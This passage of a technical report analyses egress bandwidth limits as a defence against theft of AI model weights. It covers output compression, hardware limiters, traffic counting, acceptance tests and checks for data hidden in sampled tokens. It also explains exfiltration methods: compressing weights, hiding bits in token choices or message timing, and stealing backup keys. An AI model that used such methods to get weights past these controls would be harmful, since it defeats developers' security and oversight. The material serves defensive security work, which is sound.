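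Neither tested model is close to frontier size, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a repaired model could still write exploits or work as an agent. Still, the study gives RAND's tenfold discount some experimental support, since the small model showed little loss at k = 7 and clear loss at k = 14. A designer should use at least k = 10. A designer who takes the Llama result seriously would use k = 80, which lowers the cap for a one-year guarantee to about 6 kbit/s.

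### Changing the weights themselves

The developer might lengthen the theft by training a model whose weights are hard to compress. Compression exploits repetition, so Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. The weights became 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, though the results were noisy. In the example, this would lengthen the theft from 46 days to between 48 and 51.

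The developer could also keep changing the form in which the servers store the weights, so that pieces taken on different days do not fit together. This is possible because many different sets of numbers make exactly the same model. For instance, an attention layer uses the matrices W_Q and W_K only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, which stays the same if the developer multiplies W_K by any invertible matrix O and W_Q by the inverse of O's transpose. Greenblatt proposed shuffling the order of neurons, which also preserves the model and is very fast. The attacker would then have to either put the weights back into a standard order after each change, which is hard to do unnoticed, or send much more data.

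Brown and colleagues worked out an attack that relies on the product never changing. The attacker computes the product and uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into ordered parts, to bring pieces from different days closer to a common form. Further training then has to remove the remaining mismatch. A few tens of training steps were enough for a single layer, which the researchers moved into a smaller model, but relearning the whole model this way looked much harder. An attacker with enough hidden storage inside the data centre can also avoid the problem by saving one complete copy at a single moment and sending it out slowly. Changing the stored form therefore makes theft more laborious and easier to notice, but cannot guarantee that it will fail.

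Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, a defence that doesn't change T. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode 128 bits of information, such as the data centre and the time. Marking a layer takes a tenth of a second on one accelerator, and the researchers could still read the mark without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. If the stolen model turns up, the developer can read the mark to learn where and when the copy left. The researchers didn't test attempts to remove the mark, and an attacker who compresses the weights to 1 bit each and retrains them on a billion tokens changes them far more than the test did.

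### How much a model sends out in its lifetime

Whether a service can work under a guaranteed cap depends on how much data it has to send. Greenblatt argued that for a developer's most capable model, the total output over its lifetime may be close to the size of the model. He started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for getting the most capable model from a fixed amount of computing, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. He reasoned that customers would probably put at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on, and perhaps notably fewer, because a developer that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens a model processes are also in prompts, which do not have to be sent out.

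This leaves a wide range. The example model would train on 4 × 10^13 tokens. If it later processes the same number for customers, and a tenth of them are answers, it writes two tokens per parameter, or 200 if it processes a hundred times as many. Only the low end is close to the size of the model. Greenblatt called this ratio the main uncertainty in the proposal.

Greenblatt also estimated the weight size and output of a hypothetical GPT-6. He put GPT-4 at 10^12 bytes and assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which makes GPT-6 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. He then imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. As ordinary text, at about 4.5 bytes per token, the books would be 36 times the size of the weights. If the developer could compress them to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic,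 they would be a tenth the size of the weights. He later added a second estimate of output, based on OpenAI's published word counts, of about 2 × 10^14 tokens in six months.

Greenblatt gave about a 25 per cent chance that egress limits could, fairly cheaply, force an attacker to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights. He gave about a 60 per cent chance to the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and had spent about four hours on the post.

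Google's figures allow a rough check. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said in July that the company's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By the third-quarter call it was 32 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*, or 1.7 × 10^16 a year. (The total across all Google products is higher still, over 3.2 quadrillion a month in Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), but The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected to an earlier total of this kind that it mostly reflects computing effort rather than use.)

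These tokens include prompts and hidden reasoning as well as answers. They cover all the models Google offers through its APIs, including the smaller Flash models, which Pichai calls the workhorses. Google does not say what share of the tokens are answers from its largest model. If the share is 1 per cent, those answers total 1.7 × 10^14 tokens a year, not far from Greenblatt's second estimate.

| Form in which answers leave | Data per year | Compared with a 2 TB model | Compared with a 100 TB model |
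|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (36 bits per token) | 760 TB | 380 times | 7.6 times |
| 1 bit per token | 21 TB | 11 times | 0.2 times |
| 0.1 bits per token | 2.1 TB | about equal | 0.02 times |

If the attacker can compress the weights tenfold, every ratio in the table rises tenfold. A service of this size could then not guarantee the safety of a 2-terabyte model, even if its answers took up only 0.1 bits per token. It could guarantee the safety of the 100-terabyte model in Greenblatt's estimate if the answers took up less than half a bit per token. If the assumed 1 per cent is right, his guess about traffic has held up reasonably well, so the argument now depends on the size of the models.

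Developers mostly keep model sizes secret, and the trend is unclear. Models that reason at length before answering help, because they produce many tokens that users don't need to see and that can stay inside. But each of those tokens takes computing in proportion to the model's size, which gives developers a reason to build smaller models. On the other hand, Pichai said in July that the next frontier models need "much larger base models", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). Model size would have to grow as fast as traffic to keep the ratio steady, and Google's API traffic doubled in two quarters.

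A tight limit is more workable for a model with few users. At ten pages of ordinary text per person per day, 0.5 Mbit/s is enough for about 180,000 people. The stricter limit of 50 kbit/s, which allows for tenfold compression, is enough for about 18,000. A developer could serve its own staff, or a small group of approved customers, under a real guarantee and without clever compression of the answers. It would have to hold back images and audio, and smooth out peaks in demand.

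### The dispute among RAND's experts

The same arithmetic helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about whether rate limits work and what they cost, since they may have been picturing different services.

Supporters of an egress cap can point out that most work with the weights needs to send out little data. Inference through an API returns text. A researcher running an experiment inside the protected area usually needs a few numbers and charts, and a gigabyte a month holds a lot of those. The cap also works even if nobody recognises the attack, and the single simple device that enforces it is easier to check than all the software on a thousand servers. Greenblatt thinks a committed company could track and restrict its uploads well enough that only extreme attacks would succeed.

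Sceptics who doubt that egress limits work can point to k, the discount for compression. RAND set it at ten by judgement, and Brown and colleagues have since shown that a thief can compress weights further than developers normally do. The most capable states can also wait, so a cap that stretches a theft from minutes to weeks may only delay the loss if nobody is watching. The objection that limits are too burdensome is strongest where people routinely move large amounts of data, such as when engineers copy server logs, teams send new model versions to other sites, or products use voice or video. RAND partly agrees, saying that some researchers could use up their quota by accident and that developers may have to build new tools that send less data.

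The evidence since 2024 supports using egress limits in research environments and small deployments. It also supports the sceptics' view that, for a 2-terabyte model served through a mass-market API, a limit can't guarantee that the weights won't be stolen. If the limit is meant only to delay theft, the outcome depends more on monitoring than on the limit itself.

Both positions assume that the dangerous models are large. RAND warns that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain capabilities that are dangerous to spread. A model with 20 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 20 gigabytes. The 0.5 Mbit/s link that would take a year to transmit the example model's weights could transmit this model's in less than four days.

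## Sending less data out

Under a one-year guarantee, the 2-terabyte model has a cap of 0.5 Mbit/s, enough for about 180,000 people to each read ten pages a day. The cap depends on the size of the weights, which is hard to change. The developer has far more control over how many bits each answer needs, because text is repetitive and much of what a model writes doesn't need to be sent out.

### Compressing text with a shared weak model

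A language model picks its tokens from a fixed list. If the list has about 100,000 entries, sending each token's position in the list takes 17 bits, about half of the 36 bits it needs as ordinary text. But this uses 17 bits even for tokens that are easy to predict. Arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s, uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. It needs estimates of how likely each token is, and a language model provides very good ones.

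Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes how to use the method at a boundary. An inner data centre holds the strong model that the developer wants to protect, and an outer data centre talks to users. Both hold a copy of the same weak model, which might be an open model or an older one that the developer could bear to lose. Each request then goes through five steps:

1. The outer data centre gives the request a number and sends both inwards, along with a seed for generating random numbers if the answer involves chance.
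2. The strong model writes its answer.
3. The inner copy of the weak model calculates how probable it would have found each token of that answer.
4. An encoder turns these probabilities into a short string of bits, which crosses the boundary with the request's number.
5. The outer copy of the weak model reads the same prompt, calculates the same probabilities, and uses the bits to recover the answer token by token.

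The user receives exactly what the strong model wrote. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the weak model wrongly expects the answer to be Sydney. A token to which the weak model gives probability p costs −log2 p bits:

| Token | Probability under the weak model | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Australia | 0.98 | 0.03 |
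| is | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Canberra | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The sentence takes 5.7 bits to send, compared with 119 bits for seven token numbers. Three-quarters of the 5.7 bits are used for the one word the weak model got wrong.

To use fractions of a bit, the encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "The" gets half of the range. The encoder keeps that half, divides it among the possible second tokens, and so on. After seven tokens, the remaining range is about 0.019 wide, the product of the seven probabilities. Any number inside it identifies the whole sentence, and writing one down takes 5.7 bits, plus one or two for rounding. The decoder makes the same divisions and checks which part contains the number at each step.

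The table below shows how many tokens a link can carry in a day if it is always full.

| Bits per token | Tokens a day at 10 Mbit/s | Tokens a day at 0.5 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (ordinary text) | 2 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^9 |
| 17 (token numbers) | 5 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^11 |

If 1 per cent of Google's API tokens are answers from its largest model, as assumed earlier, that model generates about 5 × 10^11 tokens a day. At 1 bit per token, a 10 Mbit/s link could carry all of them.

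### How far text has been compressed

Fabien Roger ran an early test for Greenblatt's post. He trained a larger model from Pythia, a family of small open models, on the answers in Alpaca, a set of instructions with replies. He then trained a smaller Pythia model to imitate the larger one and measured how well it predicted new answers. Its predictions were good enough to compress those answers to less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew with the gap between them held constant, but reaching 0.1 bits per token looked unlikely without further measures. The larger model always chose its most probable token, which made its answers easier to predict than those of a chatbot that chooses partly at random. Sharing the random seed should remove much of that difference, though Greenblatt was not certain which coding scheme would do it.

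The developer can also train the two models to produce more similar output. The weak model learns to imitate the strong one, and the strong model learns to write briefly and to depart from the weak one only where it matters. This weakens security, because training the weak model on the strong model's answers is a form of distillation. The better the weak model compresses the strong model's output, the more of the strong model's ability the developer has put outside the boundary.

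The most complete measurements come from Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues at Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic, in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). They compressed logs of real chatbot conversations, using the small open model Mistral-7B as the weak model, and needed about 2.7 bits per token. They then sorted the conversations into ten topics and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each. With the right adapter, they needed only about 1.4 bits per token. When they chose the adapter from the prompt alone, which the outer side already has, they picked the right topic only 55 per cent of the time but still needed just 1.45 bits, because a neighbouring topic's adapter also helps. Role-play and fiction needed only about 0.75 bits per token.

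At 1.4 bits per token, a 0.5 Mbit/s link can serve about 4.6 million people instead of 180,000, and the stricter limit of 50 kbit/s can serve 460,000 instead of 18,000. These figures assume steady demand and no overhead. A service of Google's size would still send out too much data for an egress limit to guarantee that the weights can't leave.

Shortening the answer saves more. Rinberg and colleagues had Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, solve 90 competition maths problems and then rewrite each solution as concisely as it could. The compressed size fell from 7.3 to 3.9 per cent of the size of the original token numbers, and to 3.4 per cent, or roughly half a bit per original token, when they kept the most compressible of ten rewrites. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but saved only half the bits, because stock phrases such as "Therefore" had already compressed to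 almost nothing. Picking the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a student could follow the shortened solution, though, and customers who ask for an essay or an explanation are paying partly for the wording.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The paper's most radical method sends out only yes-or-no answers. Haiku, the smallest Claude 4.5 model, runs outside the boundary, and Opus runs inside. Haiku drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it has applied a tax only to the right items. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't count towards the egress limit because they travel inwards. The inner side can also run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. Under RAND's SL4 cap of about 25 kbit/s, the method could handle 2,500 requests a second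 at ten bits each, or more than 200 million a day, not counting the bits used to number the requests.

Rinberg and colleagues build a layered design on this protocol. Users interact only with a gateway model such as Haiku, which writes all the text they see, while the frontier model behind it sends out only yes-or-no answers. More capable models are allowed to send out fewer bits. The design doesn't help if even the gateway model would be too dangerous to let someone steal.

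According to the paper, the ten answers close 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The gap is the set of problems that Haiku initially got wrong and Opus got right. Haiku might improve just by checking its own work, so the researchers also had it answer its own questions. The table shows the share of problems in the gap that Haiku then solved.

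| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

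Across all 557 problems, Haiku solved 19 per cent when it answered its own questions and 21 per cent when Opus answered them. The bits that crossed the boundary therefore account for about two percentage points, and most of the improvement came from extra computing outside the boundary. The 72 per cent figure is based on 12 problems.

The paper's most striking compression ratio, 0.0006, comes from AIME, the benchmark where the protocol did worst. Ten bits replace solutions averaging 1,083 tokens, but every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to send the answer itself, and Opus gets 94 per cent of the problems right.

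The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether Opus could see the correct answers while it replied. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solution and a judge model could stop the questioning early, the average gain over Haiku alone was 0.1 percentage points. Raising the number of questions to 100 brought small and inconsistent gains. The transcripts suggest this was because Haiku often checked every step of a solution whose set-up was wrong, or asked about side issues such as error handling when its program had a different bug.

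Rinberg and colleagues suggest trying the questions first, then a short rewrite if the result isn't good enough, and sending the exact text only as a last resort. This depends on a judge that can recognise a bad answer. On the graduate science questions, their judge accepted 90 per cent of the answers early, although only about 9 per cent of the problems ended up with a correct answer. For now, a developer has good reason to compress the strong model's text but little reason to replace it with text from a gateway model.

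### Keeping text inside the boundary

Some ways of sending less data need no new compression method. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, withholding the reasoning cuts the outgoing text by 95 per cent. A service that has the model write several answers and picks the best needs to send only that one. Greenblatt would store the unsent text internally for later inspection and have another AI monitor all of it, since users won't see it and so can't question it.

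The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues likewise recommends removing reasoning from answers before they leave, and sending out combined results instead of raw ones. For example, an evaluation with 10,000 answers can leave as a single score. The draft also suggests dividing the work, so that the strong model sends out a high-level plan for an experiment and less capable models outside write the code and run it. The plan may be a page long, and the code and its output can be any length because they are produced outside.

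Researchers are the heaviest internal users, and many of them never need their data to leave the site. Greenblatt proposes a middle data centre next to the inner one, where approved researchers would work. One cap would limit the data reaching it from the inner data centre, and another would limit the data leaving it. The developer could also subsidise outside customers who move heavy workloads there. Thiergart and colleagues would instead put systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave, the isolated area where the systems that read the weights run. But they also want the enclave to hold as little software as possible, and each added tool brings code an attacker might exploit. A middle zone avoids some of that conflict but gives the developer a second boundary to guard.

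### Traffic that stays large

Pictures and sound take up far more data than text, even though their ordinary formats are already compressed. The next table shows how many users each link could serve, based on the daily amounts of data per user that Brown and colleagues assume.

| What each user receives per day | Bits | Users at 10 Mbit/s | Users at 0.5 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 3.6 million | 180,000 |
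| The same plus one image | 12 million | 71,000 | 3,500 |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 243 million | 3,600 | 180 |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 93 | 4 |

Half an hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains about 4,500 words, which as plain text take up roughly a thousandth of the bits of the audio file. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from those that produce images and voice. The language model sends out text, and a speech generator on the far side of the capped link converts it to audio. This works only if the speech or image generator is a separate model that the developer can accept leaving outside. A model that produces sound or pictures directly has to send them through the capped link.

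When an agent works on a long task, what has to leave depends on where its tools run. If they run on the customer's computer, every command has to cross the boundary as soon as the agent issues it, and the agent can't continue until the result comes back. If they run inside the boundary, only the finished work has to leave, but the developer has to store the intermediate steps and let later requests refer to them. Greenblatt expects this to add a lot of complexity. Rinberg and colleagues tested their question protocol only on maths, science and coding problems with checkable answers, so their results offer little guidance for long agent tasks.

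Research data can take up far more bandwidth than text. To study a model's inner workings, researchers record the numbers that its layers produce. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, its output for a single token takes up 160,000 bits, as much as about 114,000 tokens of text compressed to 1.4 bits each. A weak language model can't predict these numbers well enough to compress them, so researchers must analyze them inside the secure network. If too much data would still have to leave, Thiergart and colleagues call for controls other than a bandwidth cap.

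### Delays, rounding errors and hidden data

Chatbot users expect to see the answer as the model writes it, so the developer must send many small messages. An ordinary internet packet has at least 320 bits of headers. If each message carries ten tokens of one answer, compressed to 1.4 bits each, the total is 334 bits, or 33 bits per token, and compression saves almost nothing. Greenblatt proposes a custom network protocol that could, for example, combine ten tokens from each of 128 answers in one message with a label of 8 or 16 bits. At 0.1 bits per token, that message would hold 128 bits of content. Users would see text arrive in bursts, after waiting for the batch to fill and for the outer weak model to decode it one token at a time. The developer also pays to run the weak model twice. The question protocol is even slower because Haiku has to draft, ask and revise before the user sees the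 final answer.

A harder engineering problem is that both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. A small difference can make the decoder choose the wrong token, and because every later probability depends on that token, the rest of the answer turns to nonsense. Using identical equipment and settings on both sides can prevent this. Rinberg and colleagues also restart the code at short intervals, which confines an error to one block. They put the overhead at about 0.125 bits per token, which is small compared with 1.4 bits but more than an optimistic 0.1.

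Rounding differences can also break the question protocol if the inner side generates the questions. To fix this, the researchers tried compressing the whole exchange, including the questions, and adding extra bits to correct the differences. This took about 720 bits per exchange, as much as a 500-token answer at 1.4 bits per token, which removes most of the reason for asking questions. The outgoing total stays at ten bits if the questions are sent inwards instead, if necessary through a data diode (a device that lets data pass in only one direction).

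Compression also increases the share of the traffic that an attacker can use. In ordinary text, an attacker can hide data in perhaps a tenth of the bits, or 3.6 of the 36 bits per token. Well-compressed text and encrypted pieces of the weights both look like random bits, so an attacker who controls the inner side can send a piece of the weights in place of a compressed answer. The outer data centre will decode it into fluent text like the weak model's. The user gets a poorer answer, but a format check doesn't detect the swap. The attacker can now use nearly all of the 1.4 bits, so although the traffic has shrunk 26-fold, the amount that can be stolen with each token has fallen less than threefold. This doesn't affect a developer that wants a guarantee, because it already assumed that the attacker controls the whole link, but a developer that set its cap by assuming f is 0.1 has to recalculate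 the theft time with f close to 1.

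## Enforcing the limit and checking what passes through it

Every theft time calculated so far assumes that an attacker cannot raise the limit. Someone who controls the servers can change any setting stored on them, so something outside the servers has to enforce the limit. Even then, a compromised server can hide data in the answers that the limit lets through, so the developer needs a separate check for hidden data.

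### Software quotas, hardware limiters and slow links

A software quota is a limit set in a program that runs on the servers, or on network equipment managed by the servers' administrators. It is cheap and can set a different limit for each user, and RAND accepts it at SL3. It stops an employee who uses ordinary tools, but anyone with administrator rights can switch it off.

A hardware limiter is a separate box on the outgoing cable that forwards data up to a set rate and delays or drops the rest. Most limiters give the sender an allowance that refills steadily, so that short bursts can pass. If the rate is r and the largest stored allowance is b, at most r × t + b can leave in time t. With r = 0.5 Mbit/s and b = 10 megabytes, that is 5.4 gigabytes a day plus 10 megabytes. The limit withstands a full compromise of the servers only if nobody can change the box's settings from the servers'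 side. An ordinary network switch with a rate setting does not meet this condition if administrators manage it over the same network the servers use.

A slow link uses hardware that cannot signal any faster. One old Ethernet standard runs at 10 Mbit/s, and an ordinary serial port runs at about 115 kbit/s, which is between the 50 kbit/s and 0.5 Mbit/s caps calculated for the example model. The receiving chip sets the limit, not the cable, because a better transmitter can push more data through the same copper. An attacker can change what a server sends but cannot make a receiver with a fixed clock read faster, so the receiver belongs in a locked box on the outer side.

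| | Software quota | Hardware limiter | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the servers | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Attacker also has the network administrators' passwords | Fails | Holds only if nobody can change it remotely | Holds |
| Attacker can enter the room | Fails | Fails | Fails, since a new cable bypasses it |
| Developer needs more capacity | Change a setting | Visit the box | Replace the part |

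### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware enforcement under control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The number comes from the security control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, whose version requires only that an organisation prevent exfiltration and test for it as often as it chooses. The draft adds a physical limit on everything leaving a weight enclave, low enough that the weights cannot get out within an acceptable time even if nobody notices the attempt. It also requires bandwidth accounting, analysis of traffic patterns and monitoring for hidden data, with the limit still in place if these fail. A companion control, SC-7(21), forbids network connections between enclaves. Any transfer too large for the limit must be made on encrypted drives.

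The draft leaves the bandwidth cap as an open question and doesn't say how often to run the exfiltration tests. Two companies could therefore both claim to meet SC-7(10) with caps that differ by a factor of a thousand. An assessor should ask what each company based its cap on, namely the size of the weights, the assumed compression and how long the weights must stay secret.

### Counting the data independently

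A faulty or tampered limiter may report a normal rate while letting more through, so the developer should also count the outgoing data independently, for example with a fibre splitter. The splitter diverts part of the light in an optical cable into a second fibre, which leads to a counter that can receive data from the link but has no transmitter to send any back. The splitter has no power supply or software, so nobody can switch it off remotely.

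The counter belongs on the outer side of the limiter and should count all traffic on the fibre, including packet headers and error messages, because an attacker can hide data in any of it. Staff can then compare three daily totals: the counter's, the limiter's, and the size of the answers in the API's log plus an allowance for headers. If the counter's total is higher than the limiter's, either data is bypassing the limiter or the limiter is misreporting. If both are higher than the total from the log, the servers are sending something the API did not record. Each counter measures only its own fibre, so every cable out of the building needs one, including spare lines.

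### Administration traffic, logs and backups

Engineers who log in from outside receive the output of their commands, which can contain pieces of the weights. A remote desktop session sends images of the screen and can use several megabits per second, enough to exceed a 0.5 Mbit/s cap on its own, while a text session needs far less. To reduce this traffic, engineers can work at terminals inside the protected area or choose from a fixed list of commands that return short results. Any output still sent outside counts towards the total cap.

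If 1,000 servers each write one kilobyte of logs per second, they produce 8 Mbit/s, sixteen times the cap, so the full logs should stay inside and only alerts and summary figures should leave.

Backups can defeat an egress limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes an attack in which someone steals an encrypted backup from a less protected system, then needs to get only the key out of the main one. A 256-bit key passes through even a 25 kbit/s link in about a hundredth of a second. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend protecting backup keys in hardware and restricting and logging every restore. If the backups are also kept inside the protected area, a stolen key can't be used to decrypt anything outside it.

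### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. According to the announcement, the controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and Anthropic's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. As described, the limits give more time to detect a theft but do not guarantee that the weights stay inside.

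The announcement doesn't specify the size of the cap, which links and sites it covers, whether separate hardware enforces it, or who can approve an exception. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

### How a limit fails

Most of the failures in the table below need no skill on the attacker's part, because the developer's own staff create the gap.

| Failure | How it happens | Signs |
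|---|---|---|
| Exempted link | A team gets a fast cable to move a new model version, and nobody removes it | A live port that the wiring plan doesn't explain, or a cable without a counter |
| Limit raised under load | Answers queue at a busy time, and the engineer on duty raises the cap | The limiter's setting differs from the approved one; the daily total exceeds 5.4 gigabytes |
| Traffic split across routes | An attacker sends a piece of the weights over each of several links | Every link is under its own limit, but the sum is over the site's |
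| Allowance refilled | Restarting the limiter restores its stored allowance | Frequent restarts |
| Message timing | A compromised server delays messages by amounts that stand for data | Delays that don't follow the load, while byte counts stay normal |

Small lapses can let out a lot of data. If an engineer raises the cap from 0.5 to 10 Mbit/s for one weekend, 216 gigabytes can leave, more than the 200 gigabytes that RAND counts as the useful part of the example model. If a limiter with a 10-megabyte allowance restarts every minute, refilling the allowance each time adds 1.3 Mbit/s.

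A compromised server can leak data through the timing of its messages, too slowly to send out the weights but fast enough to send a key. If it sends 500 messages a second and chooses one of four delays for each, every message conveys two bits through its timing. At 1,000 bits per second, the 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to send, while a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths. A box outside the servers has to do this, because a compromised server would ignore the rule.

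### Acceptance tests

An assessor can test a limit with a file of random data as large as the weights. For the 0.5 Mbit/s example, these tests cover the failures above:

1. Give a test team full administrator rights on the servers and a receiving machine outside. If the team sends on every route at once for 24 hours, no more than 5.4 gigabytes plus the stored allowance should arrive.
2. Have the team try to change the limiter's settings from every network it can reach. All attempts should fail and raise an alarm.
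3. Restart the limiter repeatedly during a transfer. The total should not rise.
4. Cut the power to the limiter. The link should go dead and not revert to full speed.
5. Send exactly 1 gigabyte. The limiter, the counter and the log should agree once headers are included.
6. Trace every cable that leaves the room by hand and match it to the wiring plan.
7. Start a transfer without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop it. That time has to be much shorter than the calculated theft time.

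The team should repeat the tests after every change to the network, because earlier tests don't cover a cable added later.

### How ordinary answers can carry hidden data

A service can pass all seven tests and still leak data through the answers it has to send out. For each token in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would be reasonable, such as "But" or "However" at the start of a sentence. An attacker who controls the sampler can use secret data to choose between them. The answer still reads normally, but an outside helper who knows the rule can recover the data from the text.

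The amount of hidden data can't exceed the randomness in the text, but an attacker may get close to that limit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that implies that, if ordinary cryptography works, some method of hiding data will evade every practical check that looks only at the text.

Karvonen (2024) had earlier proposed this kind of check in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A small language model processes everything that leaves, and the system blocks or flags data whose perplexity is too high, meaning that the model predicts it poorly. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so text that compresses to 1.4 bits per token has a perplexity of about 2.6. Random data written as tokens from a list of 100,000 would score close to 100,000. The filter doesn't have to cover all traffic.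 Karvonen calculated that with 1 gigabyte a day of unfiltered traffic, a 2-terabyte model would still take 2,000 days to leave.

A commenter on the post objected that an attacker can hide data in the choice between unsurprising words. He added that the developer could compress any text predictable enough to pass the filter, and that compression gives a hard limit on the number of bits. Someone replied that the filter is useful against an attacker who controls only some of the machines, and that very predictable text has less room for hidden data. The objection is stronger. With little overhead, the filter stops someone from dumping raw weights into the answers, but it gives no figure for how much a careful attacker can still send.

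### Recomputing answers with the same random numbers

A developer can do much better by checking the sampler's random numbers, which are all generated from a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, the sampler should pick the same token at each position, so a server that sends a different token has departed from the correct computation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a defence based on this check.

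The paper assumes that an attacker fully controls the inference server and can rewrite every answer, while a helper outside sends prompts and reads the replies. It excludes other ways of getting the weights out, such as message timing, developers' laptops and stolen drives. Answers leave through a separate API server, which records every prompt, answer and seed in a tamper-evident log. This server releases an answer only if there is a matching prompt.

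The paper is inconsistent about who chooses the seed. Its threat model lets the outside helper choose it, while an appendix requires a trusted generator that the attacker cannot influence. A designer should follow the appendix, because an attacker who can choose seeds, or retry until they get one that suits them, can send data by choosing among correct answers.

An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random, in a way the attacker can't predict. It feeds each prompt and its finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position. This processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as generating them, and it avoids the problem that one different token in a regenerated answer would change the text after it. Using the logged seed, the server then works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position and compares it with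 the one in the answer.

Checking a random sample of answers is often enough. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, 460 checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such answer, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100, however many answers the service sends in total. If an attacker alters only one answer in a million, the developer must check about 4.6 million for the same chance of including one.

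### Allowing for numerical noise

Honest servers also produce mismatches because of the same rounding differences that can garble a compressed answer. These differences arise because accelerators add numbers in an order that changes with the workload. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number of GPUs can alter a model's answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers vary even when the model always picks its most probable token.

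Fixing the seed removes most of this variation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95 per cent of the points the answers reached, all the answers that reached that point continued the same way. The figure was 99.8 per cent for a small Llama model on their own machines.

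The verifier therefore needs to judge whether noise could explain a mismatch. Many servers choose tokens by a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i, the model calculates a score ℓ_i, and the server adds a random number g_i that depends only on the seed. At the temperature used in the tests, it then sends the token with the highest total. If e is the token the verifier expects and s is the one the server sent, the gap between them is

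d = (ℓ_e + g_e) − (ℓ_s + g_s).

Suppose noise shifts each total by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The probability that noise alone puts s ahead of e is Φ(−d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The verifier takes the logarithm of this probability and flags the token if the result is below a threshold. This simplified form comes from Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. The original estimator compares the sent token with many rivals at once.

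For example, suppose the text so far is "The weather is", σ is 1 and the threshold is −5:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total | Gap | Log probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0 | −0.7 | Expected token |
| mild | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Accepted |
| warm | 3.5 | −0.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | −1.8 | Accepted |
| purple | −2.0 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 6.2 | −12 | Flagged |

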